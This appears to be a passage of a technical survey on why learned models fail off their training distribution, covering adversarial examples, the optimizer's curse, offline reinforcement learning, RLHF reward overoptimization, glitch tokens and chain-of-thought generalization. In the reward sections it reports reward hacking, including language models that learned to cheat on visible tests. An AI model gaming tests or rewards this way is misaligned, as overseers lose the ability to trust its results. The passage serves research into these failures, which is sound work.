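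| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Clean accuracy after training on the altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Keeps the other networks right | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

With the second kind of example, the new network learned from the visible animals instead. It gave 75.9% of clean test images the label that the training set had wrongly attached to their class. Even with the ordinary attack this figure was 40.4%, so the network learned more from visible content than from the perturbations. With a larger L2 perturbation the order reversed, and the network gave 27.3% of the images the wrongly attached label and 33.2% their true label.

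The comment *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* interprets the original experiment differently, as distillation, in which a new network copies an old one by training on inputs with the old one's labels. Nakkiran's images carry the attacked network's labels just as consistently, but training on them doesn't reproduce that network. Ilyas and colleagues make this point in their reply and add that their experiment works across architectures, so the new network cannot simply be recovering the old one's weights.

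The untrained-direction account predicts errors that are specific to a single network. Nakkiran pictures the gradient as a feature component along the data manifold plus a random component off it, and says his method is meant to step only in the random component. However, he measured neither component, and failure to transfer doesn't prove that an image lies off the manifold.

He also built a problem with no fragile direction in the data. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images. It was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer for almost every test image. Here the cause is overfitting, as in the tilted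 boundaries of Tanay and Griffin.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. They claim that useful non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, and that fixing the bugs would not remove this cause.

### How common each kind is

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to count the two kinds of adversarial example. For each successful attack on a CIFAR-10 network, they ran the original and altered images through four sibling networks trained from other random seeds. They measured how much the siblings' average output changed, relative to the usual difference in output between clean images of the two classes. A change near zero marks what they call an adversarial bug, an error specific to the attacked network.

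The change was below a tenth of the usual difference for 64.3% of successful attacks with perturbations of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, and 0.2% at the common limit of 8/255. Nakkiran's examples show that private errors also exist at 8/255, but an ordinary gradient attack of that size hardly ever produces one.

The private errors are also less stable. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured examples designed not to transfer, 85.7% reverted to the correct label, whereas 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the wrong one. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions insensitive to small weight changes, reduced the share of private errors at a perturbation size of 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The perturbation needed to manipulate the shared patterns stayed at 0.013 per pixel value with this method, but rose to 0.051 with adversarial training.

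The method assumes that whatever the siblings have in common comes from the data. But they also share an architecture and a training procedure, which may explain some of the agreement.

A companion experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They altered unrelated images until an adversarially trained network represented them almost like the original training images. Ordinary training on this "robust" dataset gave a network some robustness, which suggested that vulnerability is a property of the data. When Crawford and colleagues replicated the experiment, a network trained this way kept only 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most of the successful attacks also affected the sibling networks, so Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had returned.

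### Do the patterns depend on the learner?

Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that a truly useful feature should help more than one kind of learning. Following Ilyas and colleagues, they built a dataset of non-robust CIFAR-10 features. They trained networks on it in four ways: with labels, and without labels by matching different views of the same image, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with ordinary images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones.

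They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to supervised learning. But I would expect low scores even if the patterns were real, because training without labels doesn't reward a model for encoding a faint pattern when the image clearly shows something else.

 Usefulness in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues means correlation with the labels, and the low ratios don't contradict that.

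The transfer results of Li and colleagues are harder to dismiss. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks with different architectures when both were trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. The patterns that networks share therefore depend on how they learn as well as on the data.

Inductive bias may be another cause of transfer, since networks with similar biases may extrapolate from the same training data in similar ways where there are no examples. The fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues are an example. They resemble no training image, yet even networks with different architectures gave them the same label far more often than chance.

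Other studies also find that transfer depends on what the two models have in common:

- *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied how strongly the source network favoured simple functions. The strongest preference produced the most transferable examples.
- *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared architecture mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data for another.
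- *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) traces transfer between simple models to the direction that joins the class averages, which any accurate linear classifier has to respond to. It also constructs a task in which examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models.

Shared bias alone cannot explain the relabelling experiment, because the clean test images there come from the training distribution.

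### Features in superposition

A more recent proposal concerns how networks store what they learn. In this literature, a feature is a direction in a layer's activations that stands for some property of the input. A layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents 100 features, some of the directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. With directions v_i of length 1 and activations a_i, the network's reading of feature j is

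a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all i other than j.

Interference is the total amount that other active features add to a feature's reading. It stays small on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. Suppose 50 other features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, and the attacker can raise each feature's activation by at most 0.1. Raising the target directly adds 0.1 to its reading, and raising the other 50 adds another 0.5.

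Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and restores them. The rarer the features were in the data, the more of them the network stored, and the more vulnerable it generally became. Adversarial training reduced the number it stored. They could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, but they found indirect signs of it. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features, they counted 2.8 times as many active features in the last stage for adversarial images as for clean ones.

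*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which the true class can still be computed after any perturbation. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. With two dimensions, increasing the number of classes from two to eight reduced accuracy under attack from 98.7% to 11.1%.

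Their transfer results may explain why networks share some errors but not others. When the inputs varied independently, networks with different seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues narrowed the layer before the output of vision transformers and measured how strongly the overlap between class directions correlated with an attack's effect on the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly flat as the width changed. Reducing the overlap in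 that layer did not protect the classifiers, so most of their vulnerability must have another source, possibly superposition in earlier layers.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. When a task is easy for the network's size, adversarial training can increase the number of features.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with non-robust features. In a toy dataset with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak ones, which left fewer features to overlap. The design made this outcome likely, because the allowed perturbation was at least about five times as large as a typical weak feature.

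### Whether the accounts conflict

Suppose that photographs of dogs and cats each contain the animal's shape and a faint texture specific to that animal. A network can correctly learn that shape and texture each predict the label. An adversarial cat image combines a cat's shape with a dog's texture. Adding dog texture pushes the network toward the label "dog", and the attack transfers to other networks, because texture is predictive but fragile. No training photograph combined a cat's shape with a dog's texture, so the image is off-distribution, and training could not correct the network by teaching it which feature should decide the label. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that attacks on superposition will generally leave the data manifold, because natural inputs do not activate features in those combinations.

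The accounts still make different predictions.

| Account | Distinctive prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained directions | Smaller initial weights make attacks harder | Confirmed in small digit networks |
| Non-robust features | Training on relabelled adversarial images gives good accuracy on clean ones | Confirmed for ordinary attacks, but not for those of Nakkiran |
| Superposition | Removing the overlap between features removes the vulnerability | Confirmed in toy networks, but not in image classifiers |

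The two explanations conflict when the fragile pattern carries information that the visible content lacks. In the two-coordinate example, no training data are missing. The first coordinate points to the wrong class 16% of the time, so the data contain many inputs whose coordinates disagree, and these inputs show that the second coordinate is more reliable.

If the first coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, it would separate the classes almost perfectly. The best weights would then be 100 and 40, and an attacker who changed only the second coordinate would have to move it by 2.6 instead of 0.125. But a network that relied on the second coordinate alone would still be right 97.7% of the time, so very few training examples would penalize it for ignoring the first.

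Photographs could resemble either case. *Natural Jammers* (2026) looks for real conflicts in unaltered images by finding those that an ordinary network gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right. Accuracy can also help distinguish the two cases. If the fragile patterns carry extra information, a network that ignores them must lose accuracy on ordinary images, however much data it has. If they only duplicate what is visible, enough examples of the missing combinations should make the network robust without losing accuracy.

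## What happens when an optimiser searches against a learned model

An optimiser that scores many options with a learned model and takes the highest-scoring one tends to pick an option that the model overrates. It therefore finds inputs that the model gets wrong, as an attacker does, although nobody intends it to. The largest overestimates occur where data are sparse.

### Selection for overestimates

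Suppose 1,000 options all have a true value of 0, and a model scores each with an independent error. The errors average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is 0.2 for the 990 familiar options and 1 for the 10 unfamiliar ones. One of the unfamiliar options still gets the top score about 95% of the time, and the top score averages about 1.55.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse*, three options each have a true value of 0, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

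When all options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the program picks. Suppose instead that the unfamiliar options, still 1% of the total, have a true value of −1. This is plausible for designs unlike any that have worked. The program picks an unfamiliar option about 7% of the time when it searches 100 options, 40% with 1,000 and 98% with 10,000. As it searches more options, the winner's score rises while its average true value falls from −0.07 to −0.98.

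Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that if errors average zero and have typical size σ, the expected overestimate of the top-scoring option among N is at most 2σ√(ln N), and that it can grow at this rate. Good average accuracy does not prevent bad selections, because a model can explain nearly all the variance in the true values and still give the worst option the highest score. Checking random options doesn't help much either, since the search favours options with rare errors that a random sample misses. They recommend checking the options that the model scores highest. Across 432 fitted models, a check of this kind had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with actual search performance, while the correlation for R², the usual accuracy measure, was as low as 0.33.

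Researchers often skip such checks. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that learned decision rules from data. All but two estimated the benefit of their rule with a model also learned from data, which makes the benefit look too large.

An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty. If the program in the first example subtracts two standard deviations from every score, it picks an unfamiliar option only about 12% of the time. But if one of the ten unfamiliar options really has a value of 1, the penalty also reduces the chance of picking it from about a third to about a tenth.

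### Reinforcement learning from fixed data

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible. Many methods learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after action a in state s. For each recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)),

where π(s′) is the action the policy would take next, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The data contain the state s′ but may not contain the action π(s′), in which case the target depends on an extrapolated value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

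These errors can have either sign, but the policy favours actions with high estimates, so mostly overestimates enter the targets and spread from state to state. Suppose γ is 0.99 and, in every state, the policy picks an unrecorded action whose estimated value is 1 higher than that of an equally good recorded action. The estimates for recorded actions end up too high by 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 99. If the gap is instead 2% of the recorded action's estimated value, positive estimates grow without limit, because 0.99 × 1.02 is more than 1.

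An agent that can still act will try the overrated action, get a lower reward than it predicted and correct its estimate, but one that learns from a fixed dataset never gets this correction.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the standard algorithm DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two agents on the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot and collected that data. The other did much worse in every trial. A third agent, trained on a million steps by an expert, soon began to choose actions the expert never took. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

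Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), keeps the policy near the data. A generative model trained on the recorded actions produces n candidates, a second network can shift each by at most Φ, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. In every task, BCQ matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. The values of n and Φ control how far the policy can move from the data. With one candidate and no shift, the agent only imitates the data. As n and Φ grow, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning, and extrapolation error returns.

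The other standard remedy is pessimism. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lowers the value estimates for actions outside the data so that, under some conditions, they are lower bounds on the true values. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version that subtracts a penalty where data are scarce, and notes that the policy then avoids those regions even if their true value is high. Too much pessimism also hurts in practice. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that conservative Q-learning performed worse as the share of random actions in the data rose, and *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that stronger constraints widen the gap between learned and true values.

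Explicit pessimism may not be necessary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) introduces NEUBAY, which learns a model of the environment and simulates many steps in it. It performed about as well as the leading conservative algorithms and set new records on seven datasets. Long simulations probably help because the target uses Q only at the end of the sequence. After 100 steps with γ at 0.99, an error in Q shrinks to 37% of its size in the target. But the learned model of the environment can also be wrong off the data, so the method moves part of the problem from Q to that model. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes conservatism as still a dominant view in the field, and argues against making it the first principle.

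### Designs that fool the predictor

Engineers often have records of past designs and their measured performance, but can test only a few new ones. They fit a model f̂ to the records and try to improve a design by gradient ascent on its predicted quality, much as an attacker alters an image by gradient ascent on the loss. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) observes that when valid designs lie on a thin manifold, the ascent tends to leave it and reach designs for which the model wrongly predicts a high value. These designs resemble adversarial examples but do not strictly meet the definition, because nothing limits how far the design moves and its true quality may change.

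Their remedy resembles adversarial training. During training they run 50 steps of ascent from recorded designs and add to the squared error the term

α · (average of f̂ over the designs found − average of f̂ over the recorded designs).

Minimising this lowers the model's predictions where the optimiser is likely to go. If α is too large, the optimiser cannot move away from the data.

They tested the method by proposing 128 designs for each task. The table gives the true score of the median design, averaged over eight trials.

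| Task | Best recorded design | Plain gradient ascent | Pessimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot body | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot body | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper controller | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |

Pessimism prevented the worst failures on the three robot tasks, but its median design was rarely better than the best design already on record. On the superconductor task, it gave up an apparent improvement. That improvement may not have been real, because the task's "true" score comes from a random forest, a learned model that could share errors with the model under test. Plain ascent could also do well if it stopped after the right number of steps, but finding that number requires true scores, which the engineer does not have.

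In drug design, the usual remedy is to keep the search near known molecules. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for inhibitors of EGFR, a protein that some cancer drugs target. Three models predicted each molecule's activity, metabolic stability and ability to cross membranes. When the search was unrestricted, the predictions improved while the molecules became very unlike the training data. The researchers then gave a molecule zero reward if its similarity to the nearest training example fell below a threshold for any of the three models.

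With thresholds of 0.66, 0.55 and 0.43, the search produced molecules with high predicted activity that contained a core structure typical of known inhibitors. It also found an approved drug. Setting the thresholds is difficult because the three models have different training data, and if all the thresholds are strict, there may be no molecule that satisfies them. The restriction also works against the search for novel molecules. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery* says that the more novel a molecule is, the less certain its predicted activity may be.

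### Training from human feedback

To train a language model from human feedback, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit a reward model to the choices. They then optimise the language model for a high score from the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this optimisation changes the distribution of answers, which changes where the reward model has to extrapolate.

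Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effects of optimising against a learned reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

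They tracked how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(z)/π₀(z)) over the new policy's answers z, where π₀ is the starting policy. With d as the square root of this divergence, the true reward followed

- d(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. They chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The table shows the second formula with illustrative values, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

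| KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 256 | 16 | −0.87 |

The proxy reward keeps rising throughout, roughly in proportion to d.

Gao and colleagues expect that the decline comes mainly from reward models failing outside their training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers well past the point where length helps. Random errors alone would not produce the decline. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, the true reward rises half as fast as the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues did not test their explanation directly, but larger reward models had a smaller β, which they interpret as greater robustness.

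Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide some theoretical support. They prove that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

They show that this gain is achievable by using an ideal reward model, which gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons. An answer that no comparison covers gets the average reward. Optimising harder against such a model eventually stops raising the true reward but doesn't lower it. The true reward declines only if the reward model rates unfamiliar answers higher than the evidence justifies.

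The formula also implies that when comparisons are the limiting factor, 500 times as many raise the bound by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true rewards and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of ln M fitted the peak true reward well (R² between 0.95 and 0.99), though for the smallest reward model, plain ln M fitted about equally well. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighting of sampled answers, so the result still needs testing on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

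### The divergence penalty

The standard remedy is to maximise the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The policy that maximises this gives each answer z a probability proportional to π₀(z)·exp(r(z)/λ), where r is the learned reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting policy gives them with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The learned reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others, the results are as follows.

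| λ | Probability of the rare answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A strong penalty leaves the policy almost unchanged, and with a weak one the policy comes to give mostly the bad answer that was initially rare. No value of λ raises the quality above about 0.82, although always giving the first answer would achieve 0.9. The penalty applies to every departure from the starting policy, including the useful ones.

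In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping the training early. It did not improve the true reward at any given divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also calculated that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model k times along the way would add β·d·ln k to the true reward, if α and β stay the same in every round. In the example curve, four rounds would add 1.24 at a divergence of 20, more than doubling the reward there.

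Methods that train the policy directly on human choices, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes overoptimisation as consistent across training methods and model sizes. Newer proposals include updating the reward model as the policy changes, as in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), and optimising for the worst case among plausible rewards. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises testing the policy independently of the reward model used to train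 it.

### When the reward is wrong on the distribution too

A learned reward can also be wrong on ordinary inputs, even with plenty of data, because human labels can differ from what people intend. In one well-known case, human evaluators rewarded a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out this kind of error, because they treat the large reward model's scores as the truth.

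An optimiser can also exploit a reward that was not learned from data. Drug designers often use docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. According to *In Search of Beautiful Molecules*, a generator may add long, flexible chains to a molecule because more contact with the protein raises the score, even though the chains make it a worse drug. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), language models trained with automatic checks as the reward learned to pass visible tests by cheating, and some also cheated on harder programming problems.

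Some failures could be of either kind. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Perhaps apologies occurred in the better answers, and the training data had no examples of needless ones. Or perhaps the labellers liked apologies even in bad answers. Developers can find out by asking the same labellers to judge the apologetic answers that the optimiser produced. If the labellers reject these answers, the reward model extrapolated badly, and the new judgements will help correct it. If the labellers approve of them, more such labels will only reinforce the mistake.

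A divergence penalty limits the damage from both kinds of error because it keeps the policy close to where it started. Pessimism about uncertain predictions helps only with the first kind, since a reward model trained on plenty of misleading data can make wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

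## Sparse coverage in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It learns by predicting the next token in a very large collection of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens, so nearly every prompt of substantial length is new to the model. Models still answer most new prompts well, much as image classifiers correctly label test photographs even though these lie outside the convex hull of the training images. Whether a prompt is off the distribution therefore depends less on whether its wording is new than on whether training covered its parts and the ways they fit together.

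Some tokens hardly occur in a language model's training text, and some tasks combine skills that occur there only separately. The later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests covers far fewer situations than the text from which the model learned its abilities.

### Tokens that training hardly touched

Developers usually build the vocabulary before they train the model, and from a smaller dataset. The common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. A string common in the smaller dataset gets its own token even if it rarely appears in the model's training text. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, first reported that such "glitch tokens" cause strange behaviour in GPT-2 and GPT-3. The token in their title was a Reddit username, and *SolidGoldMagikarp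 III glitch token archaeology* traces others to the code of shopping websites.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) found more sources of tokens that rarely appear in training. The token "Ostschwizertütsch" in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for programming code, came from a single file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect. Other rare tokens are fragments left over from merging shorter tokens into longer ones. GPT-2's vocabulary includes both the username "TheNitromeFan" and the fragment "TheNitrome", but the tokenizer always encodes the full name as the longer token, so the fragment almost never appears by itself.

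The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Apart from any weight decay, a training step changes a token's input embedding only if the token occurs in that step's text. Each token is represented as a list with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, so a token that never occurs corresponds to a coordinate that is always zero. Its weights don't change, for the same reason that first-layer weights don't change in directions that the data don't span. Here this holds even with the Adam optimiser, because rescaling a gradient of zero still gives zero. The embedding keeps its random initial values, or shrinks towards zero if weight decay applies.

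Each token also has an output embedding. The token's logit is the dot product of this embedding with h, the model's internal state at the last layer. Output embeddings change at every step, whether or not the token occurs. If a token is never the right answer, plain gradient descent with step size η changes its output embedding by

−η · p · h

each time, where p is the probability that the model gave the token. All such tokens therefore drift in roughly the same direction, away from the average h.

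Land and Bartolo use both effects to find under-trained tokens. If a model has separate input and output embeddings, they rank its tokens by the length of the input embedding. If it uses one set for both, they average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, and rank the other tokens by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as that average. They then prompt the model to repeat each of the top 2% of candidates, and count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% in every prompt.

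They could check the method on OLMo because its training data are public. The rankings closely followed how often each token had occurred in training, and the top 2% included 175 of the 191 tokens in the tested vocabulary that failed the repetition test. The length of an embedding is a less reliable guide when nobody knows how the developers applied weight decay. A commenter raises this objection to *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, which uses the embeddings of an open OpenAI model to infer what text the company trained on.

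Under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The number depended heavily on whether a model's training text matched the data used to build its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-NeoX, which used the same dataset for its training and its tokeniser, had 10. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokeniser with different training text and had 178. GPT-2 XL had 67, while GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokeniser, had 200. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed under-trained tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. These comparisons are good evidence that missing data cause the problem, although the models also differ in other ways.

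Models often cannot repeat under-trained tokens. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o replaced many of these tokens with unrelated text and then could not tell the wrong output from the input, or they repeated themselves endlessly.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, cite reports that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. They also tested every token in several open models by asking the model to repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one of these tasks for 11.86% of its tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B for 17.17%. Most of these tokens are probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense, since counting the letters in a token can be hard even if the token is common.

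In one example, a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library. Without the space, the name becomes the single token "fortawesome", and the model describes a game about building forts. This comes close to an adversarial example that nobody had to search for. Across ten models, replacing glitch tokens with shorter tokens that spell the same text fixed 85.10% of them, with no change to the models. In those cases, the models could handle the text, and only the original encoding caused the failure.

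### New combinations of familiar skills

Combinations are harder to study, because nobody knows exactly which ones appeared in a large model's training data. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch on an artificial task. The inputs are short strings of letters. One operation, f₁, shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, f₂, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to write out the intermediate steps before the answer, a format known as chain of thought.

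The models got the whole chain right every time on pairs of operations from training, but only 0.01% of the time on f₂f₂ after training on f₁f₁, f₁f₂ and f₂f₁. Their intermediate steps on f₂f₂ were correct, but their final answers were wrong. Models trained only on f₁f₂ wrote the wrong steps for f₂f₁ but reached the right answer, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

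Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often because they added or dropped letters to make four. Inserting a meaningless token into the prompt harmed performance more than deleting or replacing one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

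The training set used by Zhao and colleagues explains their most dramatic result, so no general claim about reasoning is needed. In the three training pairs, every chain that begins with f₂ continues with f₁. The rule "after f₂, do f₁" therefore fits the data as well as "do whichever operation comes next in the prompt", just as the sine and its polynomial both fit the training interval. Only examples of f₂f₂ can separate the two rules, but few are needed. They found that models adapted quickly once new combinations made up about 0.015% of the data for further training.

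They also offer a theorem, but it only gives an upper bound on error, so it cannot predict failure. If the loss never exceeds B, the bound includes a term equal to 2B times the distance between the training and test distributions, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For combinations that never occur in training, the distance is 1. The bound is then at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support any conclusions about reasoning models. Zhao and colleagues also trained larger models, and they got similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and LLaMA3-8B, which weakens this objection. Goedecke's other main objection is that the task is computation rather than reasoning. He argues that reasoning models choose between approaches and turn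 back when one fails, while a fixed sequence of letter operations allows no choice of approach. He also points out that people reason badly outside their field, and that Zhao and colleagues don't compare their models with people.

A similar task with more variety gives much better results. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on chains of five operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates, and tested it on chains of up to nine steps.

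| Length of training chains | Steps written out? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 | yes | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 3 | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

With five operations there are 125 possible chains of three, so a shortcut like "after f₂, do f₁" would soon fail in training. Writing out the steps also helps, because after each step the model records the current sequence and the remaining operations, so the next step looks like the start of a shorter problem. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%. Written steps turn one unfamiliar problem into a series of mostly familiar ones, somewhat as the inputs sin x and cos x kept every test point on the training circle.

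The conversion is incomplete. If errors were independent and each step were as reliable in a nine-step chain as in a three-step one, a model that scored 99.3% on three steps would score about 98% on nine. The model scored 79.3%, so the steps must get harder in long chains. One possible reason is that the lists of remaining operations are longer than any in training.

In reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, it is now an open question whether training the skills separately is enough. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on single insertions and deletions in data structures with models trained on whole series of them. Training on series improved performance on both tasks, while training on single operations hardly helped with series. Coverage explains part of this difference,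 because a series passes through intermediate states that may never appear as starting points in single exercises.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a model that could already compute two string functions learned through reinforcement learning to apply one after the other, even in new combinations and longer chains. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts did not help unless the model had first seen some two-part examples.

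The two results may differ because the models had different chances of succeeding by luck at the start. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on word problems of 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 128 attempts was right. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, made more problems solvable, including some with 15 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems within the original range only made the models more consistent on problems they could already solve.

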